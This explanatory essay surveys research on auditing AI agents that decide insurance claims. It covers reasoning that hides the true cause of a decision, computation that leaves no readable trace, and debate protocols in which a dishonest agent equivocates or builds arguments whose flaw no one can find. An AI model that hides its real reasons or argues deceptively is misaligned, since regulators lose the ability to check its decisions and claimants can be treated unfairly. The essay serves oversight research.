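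Agents that decide partly at random need repeated runs. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) had AI agents look for patterns in simulated financial data. Two runs of the same agent on the same data reached opposite conclusions 12 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the model. If a claims agent varied that much, running each of 300 claims once with each postcode would produce 36 to 60 changed decisions even if the postcode had no effect.

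Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, deal with this by running each version of a prompt 30 times. They count an edit as having an effect if it changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it changes the rate by at most 15. They discard edits that fall in between, which is sensible in research, but a regulator can't discard cases. Suppose the agent denies the kitchen claim in 3 of 30 runs when the address is across town and in 9 of 30 when it is the customer's own. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large (20 points) in that direction about one time in 20. If the rates were the same over 300 runs of each version, chance would no longer be a reasonable explanation.

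### Claims that the rule does not settle

The regulator also has to check the rest of the rule, which covers lapsed policies and excluded damage. Many claims have a clear answer, but others don't, such as a claim for a pipe that dripped for a month and then burst.

Even a numerical rule can leave a case unsettled. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) translates a European standard for spacecraft electronics into a small neural network. The standard limits the voltage on a transistor to 80 per cent of its rating or to a limit found by radiation testing, whichever is lower. O'Hare checked the network against the rule on all 33 million valid inputs and found no disagreement. But the second limit is blank until somebody tests the part. O'Hare treats a blank as "pending" rather than "accept", and notes that the standard doesn't specify this. The check therefore shows that the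 network matches the rule as O'Hare reads it.

For insurance claims, two assessors could sort the 300 files into "pay", "deny" and "not settled" before they learn what the agent decided. Suppose they agree on a clear answer for 230 files, and the agent's decision differs in seven of them, or 3 per cent. If the insurer could sort the files afterwards, it might argue that five of those seven were ambiguous, which would reduce the errors to two in 225, or 0.9 per cent. The regulator should also publish the share of unsettled files, because a rule that settles only a third of claims commits the agent to very little.

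The postcode test also works on the unsettled files, since it compares two decisions by the same agent. The rule may allow the insurer either to pay or to refuse when a dripping pipe bursts, but it doesn't allow paying in one district and refusing in the other.

### Do models' explanations predict what they do?

Several studies in 2026 measured how well a model's explanation predicts its answers to related questions. Their results bear on how much a regulator could learn from an explanation that an agent had committed to, although the studies did not test commitment protocols. The researchers ran the models themselves, nobody published a commitment, and no operator stood to gain from cheating.

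The most favourable results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people or situations from seven public datasets and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation, for example on whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted what the first model would answer about a similar case, which differed in at most two features and, for most of the datasets, came from the real data. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it, for 7,000 pairs of cases in all. The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

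(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. These gains were 11 to 37 per cent of the possible improvement. For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent achieves 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 per cent. Some of the shortfall arose because models don't always give the same answer twice, but this explained less than half of it for the two models that the researchers checked.

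Mayne and colleagues found that most of the gain remained when they replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations delivered 35.9 per cent of the possible improvement and the replacements 31.7 per cent. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, which suggests that they contain some information about the models' workings that outside explanations lack.

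Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. This is an incoherent pair of the kind Le Merrer and Trédan describe, and a reader who saw only the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect the inconsistency.

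Explanations helped people less than they helped the predicting models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions after seeing its answer to a related question. When people also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A customer who reads a fluent denial letter may likewise feel much better informed than she is.

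Karvonen and colleagues had the least encouraging results. They built a system that searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. In another case, a model had to choose from a list of television shows and always picked *Phineas and Ferb*. Its written reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

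When models tried to explain such behaviour afterwards, their explanations didn't help other models predict the effect of an edit. Training two models on thousands of these investigations didn't consistently make their explanations more predictive. The trained models' explanations were confident, specific and often wrong, so they helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. Training the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour was simpler and worked better. Both improved substantially, including on types of prompt they hadn't trained on, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger outside model that read the same conversation.

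It may not matter much to an auditor whether the agent or an outsider makes these predictions. In a further test, a different model trained on the same evidence about the agent predicted its behaviour as well as the agent did. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predicting model three tools for interpreting the agent's internal activations, but none improved its accuracy. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely showed that one caused the other.

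### Why the studies disagree

The two studies examined very different decisions. Mayne and colleagues used ordinary judgements based on a short list of facts, so an explanation that names the two or three most important facts is useful. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately looked for surprising behaviour in open-ended conversations, where the obvious reason is more likely to be wrong. They suggest that this difference may explain the conflicting results. An insurer's routine decisions probably resemble the first kind, but customers tend to complain about surprising ones. An agent whose explanations do well on average may therefore do much worse on the claims that reach the regulator.

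The way follow-up questions are written also affects the results. Hong and Roth compared seven methods, such as changing "all birds" to "some birds" or adding background facts. Without explanations, people's accuracy ranged from 36 to 82 per cent depending on the method. Explanations raised accuracy by 6 points with one method and lowered it by 2 with another. An insurer could choose a method that gives a flattering result, so the regulator should choose the method after the insurer has committed.

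An explanation's score also depends partly on the predictor's ability. In the same study, explanations improved a weaker model's predictions by about 30 points on average and a stronger model's by about 15, because the stronger model already did better without them.

Explanations also differ in how much information they contain. A second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), had three models answer questions about a passage of text. A short explanation written after the answer improved predictions of the model's next answer by 3 to 4 points, while step-by-step reasoning written before the answer improved them by 18 to 24. But one model's reasoning also improved predictions of the other models' answers by about 18 points, compared with 24 for its own, so much of its value apparently came from what it revealed about the passage.

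Training can narrow the gap for influences that somebody anticipated. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) planted hints in questions, such as a professor's opinion of the right answer. They rewarded a model when its reasoning let another model predict how it would answer the same question without the hint. This improved detection of the hint's influence by 35 points, but predictions for ordinary related questions by only 2. The training also didn't carry over to hints that argue against an answer. An insurer could use such training to make its agent disclose when a postcode had influenced it, but shouldn't expect the agent to disclose the influence of a customer's surname as reliably.

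### Giving the agent its rule in advance

An insurer can also put the declared rule into the agent's instructions and hope that the agent follows it. Liu's experiment with research agents shows how much difference such an instruction can make. The agents had to decide whether they could forecast a series of simulated investment returns better than the historical average did. In 110 of the datasets, there was no pattern that would let them do so. Three commercial models reported success in 34, 20 and 41 per cent of these datasets, while a standard statistical test gave a false alarm in 8 per cent.

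Liu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agents to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis that there was no pattern at the 5 per cent significance level, taking into account everything they had tried. False alarms fell to 3, 0 and 1 per cent. But in 80 datasets that contained a weak pattern, the agents' detection rates also fell, from 74 to 45 per cent, from 59 to 6 and from 71 to 15. Some loss is unavoidable with a stricter standard, but two of the agents were much stricter than the rule required. A conventional test with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would have found about 25 per cent of the patterns, but these two found only 6 and 15 per cent.

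This experiment involved no commitments, and forecasting returns is very different from deciding insurance claims. Still, an agent told to deny claims only when an exclusion clearly applies might start paying nearly everything, and one told to be strict about gradual leaks might deny claims for sudden ones. A regulator that checks only for wrongful denials would miss the overpayments, though the insurer's accountants would presumably notice them.

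The commitment also needs to include the wording around the rule. In another of Liu's experiments, the agents analysed the same data with one extra sentence about earlier research. One model reported success in 34 per cent of datasets when the sentence was discouraging and 87 per cent when it was encouraging. An insurer could likewise influence decisions without changing its published rule by adding a sentence about rising fraud in certain districts.

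Liu suggests that the agent only produce a forecast and that somebody else apply a fixed test to it. An insurer could likewise have the agent estimate how long a pipe had leaked and let an ordinary program apply the 14-day limit. An agent that favoured one district could still report 13 days there and 15 days elsewhere, so the regulator would need to run the postcode test on the estimates as well as the decisions.

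## Whether the written reasoning produced the decision

Many agents write out their reasoning before they give an answer, a practice known as chain of thought. Suppose the insurer's agent does this, and the insurer commits to the text as soon as it appears. For the kitchen claim, the agent writes that the customer noticed a damp smell on 3 March and the floor gave way on 14 April, so the leak lasted 42 days. The policy excludes leaks of more than 14 days, so the agent denies the claim. Four different things might be true of this text:

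1. The insurer fixed it before the audit began.
2. The committed model wrote it.
3. Its steps are valid, given the file and the policy.
4. It produced the decision.

The published root shows that the insurer fixed the text in time, a proof of inference shows that the model wrote it, and an assessor with the file can check the steps. None of this shows that the text produced the decision. Suppose the model learned from old cases in which staff denied most claims from the customer's district, and her address alone is enough to make it deny hers, whatever the text says and even if there is no text. The policy doesn't define when a leak begins, so counting from the damp smell is a valid reading, and an auditor who examines only the denial will find nothing wrong with it. But when the same file has an address across town, the agent counts from 12 April, when water first reached the floor, gets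 two days and pays.

The address may also have led the agent to count from the damp smell, with the resulting 42 days then leading to the denial. In that case, the written reasoning produced the decision but left out the address's influence on where the count began.

### Answers that form before the reasoning ends

If a model's written reasoning produces its answer, signs of that answer shouldn't appear inside the model long before the text states it. Li, Yang and colleagues looked for such signs in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, 2026). They split each model's written solutions into steps and applied the "logit lens", which converts a model's intermediate activations into probabilities for the next word, at the end of each step. They recorded whether the correct answer had a probability above 0.3 and whether the text had stated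 it yet.

The two records agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps, averaged over seven sets of problems. Agreement varied widely with the type of problem, from 91 per cent for one model on logic puzzles to 4 per cent for another on planning puzzles. In 58 per cent of the mismatches detected, the model wrote the step after its internal answer had settled. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced it more. Much of the text therefore seems to have been unnecessary for the answer, although it looked like ordinary reasoning.

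This method measures when an answer forms, not why. An agent that immediately notices a policy has lapsed, then writes three paragraphs about it, has still given its true reason. Another agent's answer might form only in the last sentence of its reasoning, yet the claimant's unmentioned postcode might have determined it. The method also needs a known correct answer, which a disputed insurance claim doesn't have.

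In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They trained a small classifier to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through the reasoning, and compared it with an outside language model that read only the text so far. On general-knowledge questions, the classifier could often predict the answer near the start, long before the text-reading model could. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's activations and text became informative at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers' measure of the gap was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

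This suggests that the reasoning matters more when the problem is hard. Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that written reasoning improved accuracy most on problems where its timing least matched that of the internal answer. But their correlation was moderate and depended largely on one set of planning puzzles, so the result from the larger models is probably the better guide. If so, an agent explaining a routine claim is often writing up a decision it has already made, and its reasoning on difficult claims deserves more attention.

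### Computation that leaves nothing to read

A model can also do useful work that never appears in its text. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, asked 13 models to answer arithmetic problems immediately, with no written working. They then repeated the test with meaningless filler before the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every problem, so it contained no information about any of them. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

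| Model | Multiplying four-digit numbers: without filler | With filler | Several steps of arithmetic: without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8 | 81.8 | 45.8 | 57.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0 | 82.7 | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6 | 77.9 | 34.5 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |

The results without filler may matter more to an auditor than the gains from adding it. Maverick, the model that Anthropic used to test FlashProve, multiplied four-digit numbers correctly three times out of four without writing down any intermediate steps. An agent could probably weigh an address against a plumber's report in the same way, and the reasoning it wrote afterwards need not be what produced its decision.

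The gains from filler are harder to interpret. Written reasoning helps far more than filler does, and several models gained nothing from filler. In one test on an open model, the benefit remained when the researchers blocked the filler positions from drawing on the question, so some of it must come from something other than extra work on the problem. The tasks were also artificial. The experiment shows that models can compute without leaving a readable trace, but it doesn't measure how often an agent's real decisions depend on such computation.

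### Measures that disagree

Earlier research mostly looked for inconsistencies in what models wrote. A common method was to plant a hint in a question and see whether a model that followed the hint mentioned it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reported that models sometimes argued for the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, even without a hint. The paper treated consistent behaviour as necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning.

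Hints are an imperfect test because a model can omit mention of one for innocent reasons, such as brevity. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such an omission doesn't by itself prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. Researchers who examine the same texts may also measure different things. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. One looked for words mentioning the hint, while another judged whether the reasoning depended on it.

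Faithfulness scores also depend on which cases are included. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) found that keeping only the questions a model answered correctly changes its overall score. That filter leaves out the wrong decisions, which a regulator cares about at least as much.

Testing these measures requires examples where we already know whether the reasoning is faithful. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, built such examples from tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate calculations the model must have done. They labelled 3,066 pieces of reasoning from ten models and tested the leading measures on them. Most did little better than chance. The best measure for a whole piece of reasoning scored 0.70, meaning it would rank a faithful example above an unfaithful one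 about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best measure for single steps scored 0.59.

An insurer's licence that requires "faithful reasoning" therefore has to specify how faithfulness will be measured. The regulator would also have to test each new version of the model, because a good score for one version may not hold for the next. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that training a model with rewards only for correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

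### Editing a committed step

A regulator can test whether the decision depends on the written reasoning by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the decision changes. After the insurer has committed to the agent's text, the regulator edits one step, for example by changing "42 days" to "4 days". The insurer restarts the committed model from the edited text, and can prove the result because the edited text is just another input. If the model relies on its reasoning, it should now pay the claim.

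In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 12 open models. In each task, the model fills in a checklist, or something similar, that fully determines the answer. For example, a model grades a chemistry answer by ticking items that are each worth a set number of points, then gives the total. If the researchers add or remove one tick, only one new total is correct.

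The models often agreed with their own checklists but ignored edited ones. In a fact-checking task, the verdict matched the original checklist in 72 per cent of cases on average, but matched both the original and the edited checklist in only 49 per cent. The average drop was between 18 and 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. The largest drop came when the biggest model, Qwen3-235B, had to trace a short program line by line and give the output. Its answers matched its own trace 74 per cent of the time but matched both the original and the edited trace only 16 per cent, apparently because the model could work out the output directly from the program. Telling models to trust the edited version over everything else didn't reliably help.

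An agent good enough to decide a claim from the file alone may likewise not rely on its written reasoning. But an unchanged decision doesn't prove this, because it has at least two other explanations.

One reason a decision can survive an edit to the reasoning is that the model noticed the edit and repaired it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) interrupted nine models partway through problems they could solve and inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters or unrelated text. The models still reached the right answer in most cases, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check". If the regulator writes "4 days" and the agent goes back to the file, finds the two dates and corrects the figure, the denial stands because the agent was reading its reasoning carefully.

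The other explanation is that the reasoning steps are redundant. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, because a model could usually recover the answer from the other steps. The kitchen text might mention the 42 days, the swollen floorboards and the mould, and any one of them might be enough for the model to reach the same answer.

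If an agent gives the same answer after its written reasoning is altered, that does not prove the reasoning was for show. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) audited 30 pieces of reasoning from an agent based on GPT-4o and found that contradicting the first step left the final answer essentially the same in 77 per cent of cases. In one case, the audit forced the agent to begin by denying that humans cause global warming, and its conclusion was almost identical to the original. Khanzadeh treats such results as proof that the reasoning is for show, but also reports that the agent often spotted the contradiction in a later step and corrected it, as a careful reasoner would.

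A regulator can reduce the ambiguity by editing every step that supports the same conclusion and requiring a decision immediately afterward, so that the agent can't write a correction first. It could also edit a fact that the file leaves open, such as when the leak began, so that the new text doesn't contradict the evidence. Von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing the reasoning lowered accuracy, so the regulator should also reword some steps without changing their meaning, to see how many decisions change from rewording alone.

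### When the decision does change

A changed decision is better evidence, but it can overstate how much the agent relied on the text in the original run. A model may follow an edited sentence even if it reached its earlier answer another way. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) measured the difference in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*. Their models looked up chains of facts about made-up names and wrote down each intermediate result. In one test, the researchers edited a written result. In the other, called activation patching, they left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activations at that point with those from a run in which the result was different.

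For a model with 4 billion parameters, editing the text produced the predicted new answer in 88.2 per cent of cases, and replacing the activations did so in 76.9 per cent. The gap was widest on the easiest problems, at about 20 percentage points. The researchers recommend treating scores from text edits as upper limits. Even so, most of the written steps in this test affected the answer, which is more encouraging than the results on checklists. This is probably because the small model needed to write the steps down, whereas a larger one might have done the lookups without doing so. Replacing activations also requires access to the weights.

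Neither kind of edit tests whether the address shaped the text. The regulator can test this by having the agent reason about the kitchen file twice, once with each address, and then pairing each text with each file, which takes four runs. If the agent denies the claim whenever it continues from the text about the damp smell, whichever address is in the file, then the text determines the decision and the address influenced the text. If it denies the claim whenever the file has the customer's own address, whichever text it continues from, then the text doesn't determine the decision. Either result shows a breach of the promise about postcodes. The plain postcode test would have revealed that breach anyway, but the extra runs help the insurer find the cause.

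### Letting a program make the decision

An insurer can avoid much of this uncertainty by taking the final decision away from the model. Somov and colleagues tried this with eight models. Each model filled in its checklist as before, then passed it to a program that worked out the answer. The gap between original and edited checklists, which had been as large as 63 points for one model, fell below 3 points in most cases. The remaining failures came mostly from small models that had trouble copying the checklist into the program.

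*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier method, Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into a program in Python or a logic language, and running the program gives the answer.

For the insurer, the declared procedure would be a short program that it commits to in January. The agent reads each file and fills in a form that records whether the policy has lapsed, what caused the damage, and when the leak began and ended. The insurer commits to the form, and a separate executor applies the program. If the program denies the kitchen claim because 42 is more than 14, that comparison is the full reason for the denial. Anyone can test this by changing the 42 to 10 and seeing the program pay the claim, because the program will use the edited value rather than correct it. If the form is incomplete, the program can send the claim to an employee.

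The insurer loses some flexibility, since nobody can write a program for "did not take reasonable care". It could instead let the agent write a new plan for each claim and commit to it before the executor runs it. That would cover more situations but bind the agent less, because an agent that writes its own rule for each customer has much of the dishonest bouncer's freedom.

### VeryTrace

Agents already produce a great deal of reasoning in ordinary prose, and somebody has to turn it into something a program can check. VeryTrace, which Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) present in *VeryTrace*, does this by translating each sentence into a step of a fixed type, with a list of the earlier facts and steps it relies on. The kitchen reasoning might come out like this:

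| In the agent's text | In VeryTrace's form | How it checks the step |
|---|---|---|
| The damp smell began on 3 March and the floor gave way on 14 April | Starting facts | A separate model extracts them from the file |
| The leak lasted 42 days | A computation: the second date minus the first | A program repeats the subtraction |
| The policy excludes this leak | A deduction from the 42 days and the policy | A language model judges whether it follows |
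| Deny | The conclusion | A language model checks it against the earlier steps |

The model that extracts the facts isn't given the agent's reasoning. If it were, it might leave out a fact or rule that the reasoning violates, which would make a bad argument look consistent. When VeryTrace finds an error, it reports the faulty step to the agent, which then revises its reasoning. This repeats for up to five rounds.

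This raised a reasoning-trained Qwen model's score on a mathematics competition from 25 to 27 problems out of 30. The success rate for guiding a simulated robot through a grid rose from 60 to 89 per cent. On questions about family relationships in short stories, accuracy rose from 36 to 70 per cent, but a simpler method in which the model questions its own answer did equally well.

A program could carry out 81 per cent of VeryTrace's checks on computation steps in the mathematics problems, but only 3 per cent in the family stories. A language model had to judge the rest. Insurance claims about leaks are probably closer to the stories, because they depend on plumbers' descriptions and policy wording.

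The checker also makes mistakes. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, it accepted 9.7 per cent of faulty solutions and rejected 11.4 per cent of sound ones. If it performed as well on the insurer's claims, and the reasoning was faulty in 500 of the month's 10,000, it would pass about 49 faulty arguments and reject about 1,080 sound ones. Roughly 70 per cent of its rejections would be false alarms. The checker could help a regulator choose which claims to read, but a rejection alone shouldn't count as a breach.

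Zhong and colleagues designed VeryTrace to make answers more accurate, not to show how they were produced. It tests whether the steps of an argument are valid, but a valid argument may have had no part in the decision. The rounds of revision could make an audit less informative, because an insurer could keep sending a poor argument back until it passed. The insurer should therefore commit to the original text and to every revision. To ensure that the translated reasoning determines the decision, the insurer would also have to let an executor run the translation and accept the result.

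### How the facts get into the program

Even a perfect executor runs a program that somebody chose on inputs that somebody supplied. The insurer may have set the 14-day limit because its engineers found that pipes leak slowly before they fail, or because its managers noticed that the limit would exclude most claims from older housing. The program runs identically in both cases. A commitment fixes when the insurer adopted the limit, but evidence of the managers' motives has to come from internal emails and witnesses.

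The inputs are a problem in every claim. An agent that dates the leak differently in different districts will enter those different dates on the form, and the program will correctly deny the claim with one date and pay it with the other. The bias has moved from the decision to the form, where the postcode test can detect it more easily because two dates are simpler to compare than two essays.

The insurer can close part of this gap by defining its terms. If the January program states that a leak begins on the day somebody first sees water, the agent has much less room to choose. The insurer can also separate tasks as VeryTrace does, giving the model that fills in the form a copy of the file without the address. A proof of inference would then show that the model's input contained no postcode, which is stronger evidence than any number of unchanged decisions. The model could still guess the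 district from the plumber's letterhead or the customer's surname, so the insurer would have to remove those too, and the kitchen photographs may contain clues that nobody thinks to look for.

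## Questioning a committed argument with other models

A program can check whether 42 is more than 14, but nobody has written one that decides whether a customer took reasonable care of her pipes. If a denial depends on a question like that, the agent has to argue in prose and a person has to judge the argument. A complicated claim might need an argument of several hundred steps, and a regulator with 300 claims to check won't want to read every step. Research on debate between AI models offers a way for a judge to gain some confidence in a long argument while reading very little of it.

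In the simplest version, the agent writes out its whole argument in numbered steps and the insurer commits to it. A second model, the critic, reads the argument and names one step it considers wrong. A human judge reads only that step and the earlier ones it relies on. The agent wins if the step is sound, and the critic wins if it isn't.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how few bits the judge has to read when each step combines two earlier yes-or-no values. In an argument with *s* steps, the critic needs log₂ *s* bits to identify a step. The judge reads those bits and three more, which are the values the agent claimed for that step and its two inputs. The total is about 23 bits for a million steps. Steps in prose are longer, but doubling their number adds only one bit to the critic's message. The calculation assumes that the critic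 always finds a wrong step if there is one.

### Debate as an interactive proof

The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed it as a way to train models on questions that people find too hard to judge directly. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. If one recommends a holiday in Bali, the other might reply that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first might respond that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows only this line of argument, without hearing the rest of the case for or against Bali.

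In the formal version, the judge is a program whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With two perfect debaters, this judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. For example, one debater might state how many prime numbers there are below some enormous limit, and how many are in each half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too. The other debater picks that half and the process repeats, like a referee's search for the first disagreement between two computers. It ends at a single number, which the judge can check is prime or not.

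A single prover can convince a verifier of any PSPACE claim by using methods like the sum-check protocol. But those methods turn the whole computation into polynomials, and nobody knows how to express a judgment like "reasonable care" as a polynomial. In a debate, steps can be questions for a person, because the judge needs an answer to only one of them.

Debate between models depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Irving and colleagues call this an empirical matter, and they tested it with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small classifier that saw only the pixels the debaters chose to reveal. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. The result may not carry over to written arguments, because a phrase can have several meanings while a pixel has only one value.

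### Holding a debater to one meaning

*Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI that tested debate with people in all the roles. Two debaters who knew the answer to a tricky physics question argued in front of a judge who didn't, and one of them defended a wrong answer. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes. The early free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

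The dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the conversation away from their weak points. Stricter rules made the two sides narrow the dispute to one claim, but this revealed a more stubborn problem. A dishonest debater would use a term in two senses, wait to see which claim came under attack, and then pick whichever sense was convenient. In a debate about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside, one argument was that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water spills over only if the displacement of the whole iceberg, including the air, increases, and it doesn't.

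An insurer's agent could do the same with "excluded damage". Suppose the policy lists leaks of more than 14 days as an exclusion, but makes an exception for pipes hidden under a floor, and the kitchen pipe is hidden. The agent argues that the floor has excluded damage, that the policy never pays for excluded damage, and that it should therefore deny the claim. Each premise is true in one sense of the term:

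| What "excluded damage" means | "The floor has excluded damage" | "The policy never pays for excluded damage" |
|---|---|---|
| Damage on the list of exclusions | True | False, because of the exception |
| Damage that the policy won't pay for once the exceptions apply | False, because the pipe is hidden | True |

If the critic attacks the first premise, the agent says it meant the list, and if the critic attacks the second, the agent says it meant damage the policy won't pay for. A judge who reads only the disputed premise will side with the agent both times.

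Barnes and colleagues' remedy is to let the critic cross-examine a copy of the agent as it was just after it wrote the argument, before it knew which premise the critic would attack. The critic asks whether damage still counts as "excluded" when an exception applies. If the copy says yes, the critic attacks the second premise. If it says no, the critic attacks the first. The critic may repeat the question about ten times, so if the agent answers at random, the critic can show the judge two conflicting answers.

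Nobody can restore a person to an earlier state, so the human debaters had to replay part of the debate when an answer came as a surprise. A language model can be restored by deleting the later messages from the text it reads. The insurer could also commit to the model and to everything the model had read when it wrote the argument, which would in effect commit the insurer to definitions that the agent never wrote down. A proof of inference would then show that the answer came from that model and that text, with no added hint about the dispute.

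Cross-examination establishes what the agent meant, but the agent may still have misread the policy. An agent that consistently reads "excluded damage" as harshly as possible will pass cross-examination, so the judge still has to decide whether that reading is fair.

In theory, cross-examination extends what perfect debaters can prove from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are too long for anyone to read in full. It may also make training unstable, because a debater benefits from agreeing with its own copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move without communicating privately. They suspect that the game has no stable solution.

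### How hard the honest side has to work

These early results allowed both debaters unlimited computing power. With real models, a dishonest debater might make a claim that takes far more computation to refute than to make. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces protocols in which the honest side needs little more computation than the argument itself, even against an opponent with unlimited power. Human judges answer a fixed number of questions, however long the argument is. The main requirement is that the agent can write out its full reasoning in a form that a person with enough time could check.

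People can answer the same question differently, so one version of the protocol has the agent state probabilities. For example, it might say that 75 per cent of assessors would date the kitchen leak from the first damp smell. If the critic objects, the judge puts the question to a panel, and the agent loses if the panel's figure is too far from 75 per cent.

A fixed number of questions can still be very large. The number depends on a sensitivity *K*, defined so that if people's answers to every question shift by up to one percentage point, the probability of the final result shifts by less than *K* points. With *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers to the one disputed question, so a practical version would need a much wider tolerance. The protocol also guarantees only that it accepts a true claim at least 60 per cent of the time and a false one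 at most 40 per cent. Repeating it independently about 130 times and taking the majority result would bring both error rates down to around 1 per cent.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Writing out every step of an argument takes a lot of work, so many debate protocols let the agent state a few broad claims and expand only the one being challenged. A dishonest agent can exploit this. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes "obfuscated arguments", which both debaters know to be wrong although neither can find the mistake.

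A simple example is a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because it has no factor below some value *X* and none above it. At least one of these two supporting claims must be false, but a critic that could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge for long, but they believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had studied. The debater splits a false claim into two plausible ones, exactly one of which is false, so that nobody can tell which. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 small claims, and one is false. A critic that has to guess which half to attack each time reaches the false claim once in 1,024 debates. In the others, the judge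 checks a claim and finds it correct, just as in an honest argument.

A denial like the one for the kitchen floor is short enough to write out in full, so this trick probably matters less for routine claims. It matters more when an agent draws on thousands of past cases to conclude that a claim is fraudulent. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90 per cent sure of something without being able to give a layperson an argument they could check step by step.

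### Letting the critic give probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the critic to find the flaw. Their protocol works roughly like this:

1. The agent, as the prover, splits its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The critic, as the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The agent picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
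4. The two sides repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a human can answer.

The agent earns points only when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error. Suppose it splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither the agent nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. The part the agent picks is probably true, in which case the estimate was off by only ten percentage points and the agent earns little. If the agent splits that part the same way, the next error is about one percentage point.

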